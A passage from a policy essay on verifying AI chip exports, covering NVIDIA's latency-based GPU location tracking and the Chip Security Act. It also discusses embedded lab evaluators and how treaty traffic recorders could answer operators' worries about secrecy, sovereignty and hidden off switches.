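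EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tracking system uses data from the servers and the delay of their signals. Delay is good evidence of distance because a host can slow a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a server whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must be within 1,000 kilometres. This method only works if the reply comes from the right chip. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200). For Hopper chips, an ordinary computer near the approved site could perhaps reply in place of a GPU that had left the country.

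Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it or for what. A foreign company can rent computing in another country without importing hardware. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such remote access. Neither the rule nor Fleet Intelligence produces the evidence about individual computations that a treaty recorder would.

### What American law requires

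As of 5 December 2026, Congress was close to making chip-location checks law but had not yet done so. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to tell whether an exported AI chip has gone to a country such as China. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and it let the department waive some of the rules.

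According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. The bill had changed little in the negotiations, so its requirements would probably apply about a year after enactment, in late 2027.

The industry's technical objection now looks weak. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in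 writing, but NVIDIA's new requirement for neoclouds also suggests that tracking is feasible.

The Chip Security Act would require reports of any chip that fails its check, but only after "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A smuggler can fly a server to another country in a day, so the Commerce Department should keep that time short. Rehman also criticises the option of "periodic" audits, because a company that knows the date can prepare. Random visits would cost about the same and reveal more.

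Even if the Act passes, it will not require anyone to host a traffic recorder. Proposals for that kind of verification are still at the research stage. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists faster development of verification technology among seven priorities for the US government, so that parties who distrust each other could reach agreements. The paper favours measures that cost little even if the most serious risks never appear. Verification research fits that description well, because a government that waits until it needs an agreement may find that no device is ready.

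Evaluators inside AI laboratories could arrive sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included them in the legislation he proposed in November 2026, and OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluator, as thezvi noted. Because they would already work in the building, evaluators could witness repairs, review updates and investigate a mismatch on the day it happens. They would still depend on the laboratory for access, so the law would have to protect that access for a foreign government to take their findings seriously.

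### Secrecy, sovereignty and hidden controls

Operators object that monitoring exposes their business. Fleet Intelligence reports how busy each GPU is, how much power it draws and what errors it has. Someone with those figures could estimate a cloud company's sales or notice the start of a large training run. NVIDIA replies that customers can read the agent's source code and inspect sample output. This shows them what leaves the server, but they have to trust NVIDIA about what happens to it next. A system designed only to verify location could send far less, perhaps just a signed reply and the time it took.

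Sovereignty is a harder objection to answer. Under NVIDIA's rule, American officials can check machines in Malaysia or France, but those countries get no matching right in the United States. Few buyers have a comparable chip to switch to. A local auditor could at least hold the detailed data and give American officials a yes or no for each site. A treaty between rival states would address the objection better, because each side would accept the other's devices in exchange for placing its own.

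Hosts also fear that a monitoring device could contain a hidden off switch. NVIDIA states that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors, and anyone can check that the published agent has none. Nobody outside the company can check the chip and its firmware as thoroughly. A later update could also add a kill switch or backdoor. Joint signing would help with the software but not with the chip.

If the link closes whenever the recorder stops, a verifier that can stop its own recorder can shut down the host's business, even if the hardware contains no hidden off switch. The agreement should therefore treat stoppages differently depending on their cause. If the recorder fails or the host interferes with it, the link closes. If the verifier switches it off or refuses to repair it, the host may keep the link open, provided that it stores the traffic and lets the verifier examine it later. The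 host could tamper with those records, so the verifier would lose some of its evidence, which gives it a good reason not to threaten to stop the recorder.
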